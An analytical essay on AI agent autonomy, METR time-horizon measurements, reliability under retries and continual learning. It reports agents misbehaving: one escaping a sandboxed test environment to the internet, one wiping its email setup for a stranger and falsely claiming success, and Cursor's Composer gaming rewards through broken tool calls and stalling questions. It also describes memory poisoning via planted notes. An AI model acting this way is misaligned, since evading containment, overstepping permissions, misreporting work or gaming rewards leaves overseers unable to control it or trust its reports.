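Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has much autonomy and little agency. Similarly, a thermostat runs for years without help, but it only measures the temperature and operates a switch. Calling a system autonomous is therefore not very informative unless one also names the job and what can go wrong in it.

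The trading program is harder to dismiss because it handles real money. Suppose it buys a stock whenever its price falls 5% below the monthly average, and sells when the price recovers. It might make a profit for years, and its owner could let it trade with the proceeds. But if a company is going bankrupt, the program will keep buying its stock as the price falls, until a person stops it. Its programmer planned for ordinary cases and left the rest to people. Traders have run such programs for decades, so a next tier that included them wouldn't be new.

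When a strong agent must ask before each purchase, it is hard to tell whether the approvals affect the results. Suppose a shop's agent proposes 200 purchases in a month, of which 190 would each earn $5 and ten would each lose $150. If the owner rejects the ten bad ones, the shop makes $950. Without her review, it would lose $550. She agrees with the agent 95% of the time, yet the shop makes a profit only because of her judgement. If all 200 proposals had been sound, removing the approval step would have changed the agent's permissions but not the shop's results.

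*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes agents left alone with a job they couldn't do. Researchers gave them the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to answer them. The original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents had dropped promising ideas after trying them on poor data, stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and broken explicit rules about paper length and how long to spend exploring. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Even so, the results clearly don't demonstrate an ability to do the research alone, although six days without help would look impressive on a chart of turn lengths.

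### Agents that exceed their instructions

In some incidents in 2026, agents did more than anyone had allowed. The Israeli news article *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* (Ynet) describes an OpenAI agent that reached the internet from a test environment that should have been cut off from it. The monitoring system detected this within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent continued for more than two hours.

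For those two hours the agent in practice worked alone, without permission. It also showed ability by getting past a barrier that OpenAI expected to hold. But it may not have had a goal of its own, since an agent may go online simply to make its assigned task easier. In that case the goal is still the operators', and the agent has misjudged or disregarded which methods they would accept.

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that this kind of explanation is common. The company analysed a million coding-agent tasks and built a live monitor for one of its agents. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that, according to the company, most incidents flagged so far came from agents misunderstanding instructions or pursuing a goal too aggressively rather than deliberately acting against Google. This is the company's interpretation of its own agents' behaviour, but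 it fits the best-documented case in *Agents of Chaos*.

In that case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and then to delete the email that mentioned it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. It wiped its own email setup after she pressed it and twice approved the step, and its owner later had to reinstall the setup by hand. The agent claimed to have deleted the secret, but the email remained on the provider's server. It could have suggested that she change the password. The agent didn't need a goal of its own to act this way. It gave a stranger's request too much weight and chose a drastic remedy that didn't work.

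Departing from instructions can also be good judgement. A guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic disobeys to keep the handler safe. Mirsky describes how an artificial agent might do the same. The agent keeps track of its standing objective, interprets the immediate command, infers the plan behind it, and checks whether that plan conflicts with the objective or the command. If it does, the agent proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, where necessary, overrides the command. The agent that wiped its email setup fails this check, since losing the account plainly harmed its owner. Investigators would need stronger evidence than a broken rule to show that an agent had chosen its own goal. They would want to see it abandon its assigned task for something else, and keep pursuing the new goal when the task changed.

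### Which kind of autonomy could mark a tier

Permission can't mark a tier by itself, because an owner can change it in a moment. A deployed agent needs permission to hold and spend money, but so does the trading program. Practice is a poor marker too, since it depends on how experienced and patient the users are. An agent that chose its ultimate goals would differ in kind from today's agents, but none of the incidents above shows such an agent, and an agent could accumulate value without choosing its ultimate goals.

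The ability to work alone is a better candidate, provided that someone specifies the job and the period. An owner could run a version of the assisted evaluation on real work by giving the same agent the same job with a supervisor on call and then without one. If the results without the supervisor are worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance, the agent has met the criterion, and the owner can stop paying the supervisor. The job would have to include unforeseen problems, or the trading program might pass. The agent could still turn down work, stop safely or pay an expert for advice, as long as it recognised the need itself.

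The worst mistakes may be too rare for such a trial to catch. If an agent makes a ruinous error in one job out of 1,000, a trial of 100 jobs will miss it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), and the owner will dismiss the supervisor because the trial showed no errors.

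## How long a task an agent can finish, and how reliably

An agent can safely work unsupervised only if it can finish tasks of the relevant length and hardly ever makes a ruinous mistake along the way. Published figures cover the first condition much better than the second. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in 2025.

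### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. The researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks without such timings.

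An agent then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fit a curve to the agent's success rate *p* on tasks that take people a time *t*:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

This is an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of *t*. *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* = *h*. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the agent has a 67% chance of finishing a one-hour task, a 33% chance of finishing a four-hour task and an 11% chance of finishing a 16-hour task.

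The hours measure how hard the task is for a person. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent that checks a server all year doesn't have a one-year horizon, and neither does one that solves 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems. METR counts the maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's long tasks are ones that can't easily be divided, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new problem.

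GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its reliability varied between tasks of roughly that length. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From two seconds to 27 hours

In the first results, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3 (2025) reached 110 minutes. Between those models, the best horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days on the new set, compared with 165 on the old one. The set of tasks therefore affects the measured speed of progress as well as the horizon of any one model.

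Models soon reached the limit of what the new set could reliably measure, too. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this forecast looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

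METR then built harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days for a person, on new tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. But agents still fail half the time on tasks at their 50% horizon, and few owners would trust an agent that unreliable to run a shop.

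### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to other success rates. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. If it gets through *h* hours half the time, it gets through 2*h* hours a quarter of the time, as with a radioactive atom and its half-life. The chance of finishing a task of length *t* is:

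*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The longest task that the agent finishes with probability *p* is therefore *h* × log₂(1/*p*). For a horizon of 27 hours, that gives 8.7 hours at 80% success, 4.1 hours at 90%, and 23 minutes at 99%. The agent would finish a 160-hour task, about a month of one person's work, 1.6% of the time.

The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both. The model also suggests that agents fail at long tasks because these are chains of steps in which one bad step ruins the whole task, and agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

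If agents failed at a constant rate, their 80% horizons would be about three times shorter than their 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found METR's measured 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter. In the forum post *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) relays METR's 50% and 80% horizons for GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both figures for Claude Opus 4.5, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay from November 2026, gives the 80% figure for Mythos Preview.

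| Model | Measured 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | 5.2 h | about 4 h |

The prediction is too long every time, and for Opus 4.5 it is more than three times the measured value. Single measurements are noisy, but consistent overestimates suggest that the curve has the wrong shape.

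Ord has since said so himself. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that replaces *t*/*h* in the formula with (*t*/*h*)^*k*. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls as tasks get longer, and Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. The choice of curve makes an enormous difference away from the 50% point:

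| For a 50% horizon of 27 hours | Constant rate | Falling rate, *k* = 0.6 | METR's curve, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 h | 4.1 h | 6.8 h |
| 99% horizon | 23 min | 1.4 min | 16 min |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 1.6% | 13% | 14% |

Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well but give different 99% horizons, so any 99% figure quoted for a current agent depends mostly on the choice of curve. METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

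### Whether agents become safer as they go

A *k* below 1 can result from mixing easy and hard tasks in the data, so it doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 5 hours and half have one of 100 hours, and the risk within each task stays constant. The agent will finish 59% of 10-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would then predict 35% for 20-hour tasks, but the true figure is 47%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier tasks.

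Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that any curve of METR's form with *β* of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, and that no such curve can rule out a rate that rises within a task. Repeated runs of the same task can help because they show how much success depends on the task. In METR's first data set, Zhao's estimates for the five newest models count against both a falling rate and a constant one. In the data for Time Horizon 1.1, the answer depends on how the human times were obtained. The analysis assumes that a four-hour task resembles the first half of an eight-hour one, which can't be tested with METR's data.

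Experiments that lengthen the same kind of task avoid some of this trouble. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs on tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, each added step multiplied the success rate by about the same factor. This is Ord's original pattern, with length measured in steps instead of minutes. In the other eight, success followed a threshold pattern, in which strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then dropped. Tests on shorter tasks would not have revealed this drop.

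### Reliable is not the same as good on average

Two agents could each average 50% on 100 tasks if one always solved the same 50 and failed the rest, while the other had an even chance at every task. The first would succeed four times in a row on half the tasks, and the second on only about 6%. If someone can recognise a correct answer and keep the best of four attempts, the second agent does better, solving about 94% of the tasks while the first still solves half. The first agent therefore suits an owner who can learn which jobs to give it, while the second is useful mainly to someone who can check the results easily.

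Researchers call the chance that *k* runs all succeed "pass^*k*" (this *k* is a number of runs, unrelated to the one above). Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría calculated it for METR's data and found that the horizon for four successes in a row is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary one. At that ratio, a 27-hour horizon shrinks to roughly 12 hours. If all tasks of a given length carried the same constant risk, the horizon would be four times shorter, so current agents lie somewhere between the two imaginary ones, leaning towards consistency. In 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

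### Checking, retrying and recovering

The 1.6% chance of finishing a month's work applies to an agent that gets one attempt and never has its work checked. If the month is split into 20 eight-hour stages and the failure rate is constant, a 27-hour agent passes each stage 81% of the time. Suppose a test at the end of each stage detects every failure and restores the work to where the stage began.

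| Arrangement | Chance of finishing all 20 stages |
|---|---|
| No checks | 1.6% |
| Perfect check, one retry per stage | 50% |
| Perfect check, two retries per stage | 88% |
| Check that misses one failure in five, two retries per stage | 38% |

Two retries raise the month's total as much as a very large improvement in the model would. But an agent only retries when the check catches an error. If the check misses one failure in five, as in the last row, even unlimited retries would bring the total only to 41%. Software often comes with good tests, like those that caught the bug in auth.ts, but no test can show within a day whether a supplier is reliable or a price cut is wise.

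Retries also help less when an agent keeps failing the same tasks. Near its horizon, GPT-5 always solves a third of tasks, never solves another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a task in the mixed third has an even chance, one attempt per task succeeds half the time overall. Unlimited attempts would raise that only to 67%, whereas seven attempts would reach 99% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success.

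Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes within a run, though this is harder to put into a formula. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by two older OpenAI models. GPT-4 had repeated actions that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, and the later o1 in two of 32, but o1 gave up too early in half of its failures. People seem to recover better. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. If their chance of failing were the same in every minute of work, they would succeed at 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Part of that gap may come from pooling people of different ability, as Ord points out.

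### Errors that nobody can undo

Retrying works only if the agent can return to where it was. It can restore a file from a backup, but it can't get back money it sent to a fraudster or undo a signed lease.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a year, and each carries a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake that ruins the business. The business has a 37% chance of surviving the year (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368). For a 99% chance of survival, the risk per payment has to fall to about one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that an agent was that safe, someone would have to watch it make about 300,000 payments without a ruinous error.

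No small business could run that trial, so the practical remedy is to limit how much each error can lose. The agent in the phone-case shop can't place an order above $500. If one order in 1,000 is a blunder, the shop loses at most about $500 for every 1,000 orders, which it can treat as a cost of doing business. Delaying large payments, or requiring a person's approval only for contracts, also limits losses. These measures keep a weak agent from ruining the business, but an agent that needs a person for every contract has not met the test of working alone.

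Time horizons barely measure this kind of risk. Very few of METR's tasks punish mistakes, which METR lists among the differences between its tasks and real work, in a passage quoted at length in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. An agent can try a bad fix, see it fail and try another, and the run still counts as a success. A high score is good evidence of persistence, but not much evidence of whether the agent would check an account number before using it.

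### How far the hours carry over to real work

Witkin concludes from this and other flaws that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since some evidence on real work now exists, but the objections do change how the 27-hour figure should be interpreted.

Most of the tasks are software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar trends but very different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Running a shop includes some work that a computer can check, such as bookkeeping, but also a lot that it can't.

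The tasks also have clean scoring. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, though they improved about as quickly on both. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests for AI systems, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and that the models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

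The best figures from a real workplace come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents completed the company's research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon for this work is therefore probably under three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. For 80% success, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the horizon on real work at 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine in Google's, and the benchmark's horizon more than 30 times higher.

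Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors new to METR's code a few of its own software issues, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take a maintainer about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. OpenAI's result falls within that range, so the two sets of figures may conflict less than the essay suggests. However, the comparison with contractors was small, and OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's in other ways.

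OpenAI's data also show the mixing of easy and hard tasks that Zhao describes. If 46% of three-hour tasks succeed, a constant failure rate predicts 21% success at six hours, well below the observed 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. For an owner, knowing the kind of job is at least as useful as knowing its length. Work that looks finished can still need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

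Another weakness is that few people have done the longest tasks. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated the rest. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a deliberately provocative forum post, shows how much a result can depend on the human data. It uses a different measure, the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the human one, and gets 444 billion minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the result falls to 35.9 minutes. METR's own measure is far less sensitive to such changes because it doesn't depend on where two nearly parallel curves cross, but wrong estimates of the human times shift it too.

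The last objection is that people now use agents in groups, and a horizon measured on one agent may understate what a group can do. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian trade press, reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran 16 or more. A group can divide up a large job, attempt the hard parts several times and check its own work, so it can gain a great deal from retries. It gains least on the tasks that METR calls long, where each step depends on the one before. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, so a second copy may approve the first one's mistake.

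### From 27 hours to a month

Going from 27 hours to 160 takes log₂(160/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would take a little over nine months, until late summer 2027. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take 18 months, until spring 2028. Both dates are earlier than Kwa and colleagues' central estimate from 2025, which was mid-2029 for a slightly longer work month of 167 hours.

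An agent at that point would still fail at half of its month-long tasks. If the failure rate is constant, finishing 80% of them requires a 50% horizon of about 500 hours, which the current pace would reach in 15 months. Finishing 99% requires about 11,000 hours, or 31 months. If the failure rate instead falls with task length, as in Hamilton's fit, 99% reliability on month-long tasks is nearly four years away. An owner who needs near-certainty would wait several times as long as one who accepts 50% reliability, unless good checks and retries make up the difference.

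All these dates assume that the pace holds, but it might quicken because AI now does part of the research that improves AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week METR investigation that found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own use of AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that share.

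The pace might also slow, because equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody yet has enough tasks between 27 and 160 hours to know how steeply difficulty rises in that range, if at all.

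The estimate also depends on the starting point. At the same pace, going from the roughly three hours that OpenAI's figures suggest to 160 hours would take about 21 months. Agents do seem to be improving on real work as well as on the benchmark. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October was higher than their rate in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they can handle more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started giving them easier work. But a month-long job also requires an agent to use in its fourth week what it learned in its first, and a 27-hour task tests that only a little.

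## Remembering and learning across months of work

In the phone-case shop, an agent that starts every job with no memory of earlier ones can still build up money and customer reviews, because the bank and the website store them. But it can't get better at its work. If a supplier promises delivery in one week and always takes three, the agent will run out of stock on day 100 just as it did on day 1.

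An agent can carry experience forward in three ways. It can keep records to look up, such as the supplier's actual delivery dates. It can practise a skill and save the result as a written procedure or a small program. Or its developer can change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any text. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, covers all three with one formula:

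(*θ*′, *s*′) = *U*(*θ*, *s*, *e*)

Here *θ* is the weights, *s* is everything the scaffold stores (including records and procedures), *e* is the new experience and *U* is the method of learning from it. Primes mark the values after the update. In most current agents, only *s* changes between model releases.

### What agents save, and how it goes wrong

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) separates working memory, which holds what an agent needs during a task, from long-term memory, which lasts across sessions. Builders supply long-term memory in several ways:

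| Method | What the next session receives | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Everything, until the window is full | Cost rises and recall gets worse |
| Summary | A shortened account | Reasons and exceptions disappear |
| Notes | What the agent chose to write down | Notes go out of date |
| Retrieval | The few stored items that best match the current job | The search misses the item that matters |
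| Stored procedures | Instructions or code that worked before | The agent applies them where they don't fit |

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) reports that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation he had worked hard to find with it, because the reason for the optimisation hadn't made it into the summary.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) describes a test in which an agent's notes become outdated. The agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, where some tables give prices in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the table names and the format of some columns change. Agents commonly stuck to early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

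Agents also carry their own errors into later work. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play new games with hidden rules, including one about combining ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 added a rule to its own prompt to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked, instead of recording only the single failure.

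A false note can also come from someone else. Suppose a customer emails the phone-case shop claiming that refunds under $100 never require a return, and the agent saves this as shop policy. Every later session will read it as the shop's own rule. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* that planted content could spread between tasks this way, though they didn't test it. The risk seems real, given how readily the agents in *Agents of Chaos* obeyed strangers. Storing the source of each note would help, and the owner can also read the notes and delete bad ones.

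Better agents might take over more of this upkeep. *Continual Learning Exam* proposes five tiers based on how far an agent directs its own learning. At T1, fixed rules determine what the agent saves and when. At T2, the agent makes those decisions as it works, and by T5 it also chooses its own research problems. The paper places Codex and Claude Cowork at T1, with some signs of T2.

### Changing the weights

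Continual learning, in the narrow sense, means updating a model's weights from experience as it works. Many researchers also use the term for learning through notes, which causes some of the disagreement over whether agents can already do it.

The oldest difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in small neural networks in 1989. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, a network spreads its knowledge across all its weights, so adjusting them to learn something new can overwrite what it learned before. A shop agent that trained only on refund emails, for example, might get worse at bookkeeping. The brain avoids this partly by storing new memories quickly and separately in the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes slowly.

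Some products do learn from use despite this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor updates its coding model, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the model, converts their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. A full cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

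These gains are modest, and the model also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written, it also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which an observer could mistake for good judgement.

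A single shop couldn't copy this method. At 100 calls a day and 1,000 new tokens per call, its agent would need 27 years to produce one billion tokens. Composer also gets feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas a shop may wait months to find out whether a new supplier was a good choice. What Composer learns goes into a model that all its users share, so it isn't an example of one agent getting better at its own job.

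A model that keeps changing is also hard to check. A safety record from hundreds of thousands of payments applies only to the version of the model that made them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that continual fine-tuning lacks a reliable way to reverse errors. A developer can restore last week's weights, but this also removes anything useful the model has learned since then.

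### Is lasting learning the missing step?

Patel thinks employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise, more than because of their raw intelligence. Models can do some of this within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs and improve after he shows it his own rewrites, but it loses everything it learned when the session ends.

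He then argues that written instructions can't fill the gap. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one a written account of what went wrong, a method by which nobody would learn to play. Further training could teach a model a skill, but someone would have to build practice tasks for every part of every job. Patel concludes that models can't work as real employees until they learn on the job, and in June 2025 he gave even odds that they would do so as well as people by 2032.

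The saxophone analogy is the weakest part of Patel's argument. Playing the saxophone is a physical skill that is very hard to put into words, while a fact like "this supplier delivers two weeks late" fits in a note, and the agent reading the note isn't a beginner. Patel's point is stronger for work that depends on taste, such as video editing. He accepts that summaries work better in software, where most of what matters is already text.

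Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reach a similar conclusion from tests of human intelligence. They score a model on ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, but both it and GPT-4 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. They call this a form of "amnesia" in which the model has to relearn the context in every interaction. They argue that long context windows and document search only hide the weakness, and are too expensive and unreliable for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. In their view, a system that scored 90% overall but zero on this ability would still be badly impaired.

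This shows that models lack an ability people have, but agents may not need it. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately rate models without external aids, whereas people who use agents let them keep notes. Their claim about days of work is also out of date if Anthropic is right that Fable 5.2 can work on engineering problems for days. We don't yet know whether the same methods can work over months.

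The opposing view is that long contexts, good notes and frequent new models will serve the same purpose. Patel presents this view fairly in a June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If a new employee takes six months to become productive, perhaps those six months could fit into the context window. That would be expensive at current prices. After 180 days, the shop agent's history would contain 18 million tokens. Even at Fable 5.2's cached rate, rereading it would cost $3.60 per call, or about $360 a day, compared with a little over $1 on the first day. Compressing the history, in notes or in weights, therefore seems unavoidable.

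The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that once he works out how to make AI do something, that job is done. In his case the lasting knowledge is a procedure that a person found, and the next model can use it too. New models also bring their own improvements, but they come with no information about the shop's supplier, and competitors can buy the same upgrade.

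Patel's newer essay makes a better argument than his saxophone analogy. Developers can train a model on a coding task by running thousands of copies in identical environments, but nobody can replay the founding of a business thousands of times. An agent in business therefore has to learn from few, ambiguous results. Patel also thinks the lessons must end up in the model's weights, partly because compressing experience helps people to generalise. The need to learn from few results is convincing, but it doesn't follow that the lessons must be stored in the weights, since an agent might also learn quickly from a few examples in its context.

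AI developers disagree as well. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, sides with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning may be easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in December 2025 that companies would probably release an early version in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Composer's small gains fit Patel's forecast better than Douglas's.

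Whether a next tier needs lasting learning depends on what its agents are supposed to build up. A fixed-rule trading program can make money for years without learning anything, and a shop in a steady market might need only a good file of suppliers. An agent can't build up skill without learning, though it could store what it learns outside its model's weights.

### What the tests of 2026 found

A high score on a long series of jobs doesn't show that an agent learned anything, because a strong model might do each job well from scratch. *Continual Learning Exam* has this problem. It contains 120 sequences of five professional assignments, in which later assignments draw on earlier ones and an agent must pass each to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences, even with feedback and a second attempt. But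 every assignment it never reached counts as a failure. It passed the second assignment in 66% of the sequences where it had passed the first, and its pass rates on the third, fourth and fifth assignments, when it reached them, were between 69% and 85%. The low total therefore comes largely from failures adding up over each sequence, as on any long task. The paper notes that isolating the effect of learning would take a comparison with agents whose memory is reset before each sequence.

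Asawa and colleagues made that kind of comparison in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and poker. They ran each system once with its accumulated history and once without it, and measured the normalised gain:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A gain of 100% would mean experience closed the whole gap to a perfect score. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, reached 25.4%.

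Experience helped in other tests too. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 tasks in each of five fields. In 14 of the 15 pairings of model and field, the models did better when they worked through the tasks in order than when they started afresh on each one. In Li and colleagues' games, the model Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points between its early and late attempts when it had complete records of earlier games, and by 0.3 points when it had no memory of them.

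Elaborate memory systems did little better than keeping everything. Guan and colleagues' figures for two models in law, finance and healthcare give an average score of 0.47 when the models started afresh, 0.57 when they kept the context and feedback, and still 0.57 when they also maintained a library of written skills. Asawa and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% from its full history and 8.6% from a "playbook" system that cost over three times as much. A retrieval system called Mem0 matched the full history with a gain of 20.2%, although they conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory. In Li and colleagues' results, full records were best for Kimi K3 but not for Opus 5.

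All these tests are short enough that most or all of the history fits in the context window. They therefore provide little evidence about months of work, when some of the history has to be left out.

The gains can also fade within a task. Qin and colleagues gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their files and history scored an average of 24 points higher than they did without them, but the lead shrank to 1.2 points by the deadline. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly better with its history, by 7.6 points, while Opus 5 finished slightly worse. In a separate trial, the agents received only written lessons from earlier tasks. For two of the models, lessons from unrelated tasks improved the final result about as much as relevant ones. Most of the comparisons were single runs, so small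 differences mean little, but an early lead is still useful to an owner who pays by the hour.

People learn better than agents in some respects, though the difference is shrinking. In Li and colleagues' games, the best human averaged a peak score of 84.3, against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, and improved faster from game to game. But the top three humans together averaged a peak of 79.1, and Opus 5.5 had a higher average over all its games than the best human. The strongest agent isn't necessarily the fastest learner, since Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most of any model but ranked only fourth by peak score.

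### The same job on day 1 and day 100

Suppose the owner of the phone-case shop wants to know whether her agent has learned anything in 100 days. Higher profit won't tell her, because the shop now has reviews and returning customers, and she switched to a newer model on day 60. She needs a set of supplier and customer problems like those of day 1, but none that the agent has already seen, or it could look up the answers. She then runs them on copies of the shop with the same tools and time limits, changing only the model and the memory. The share of problems solved might be:

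| | Empty memory | Memory from day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Day-1 model | 60% | 68% |
| Day-100 model | 75% | 80% |

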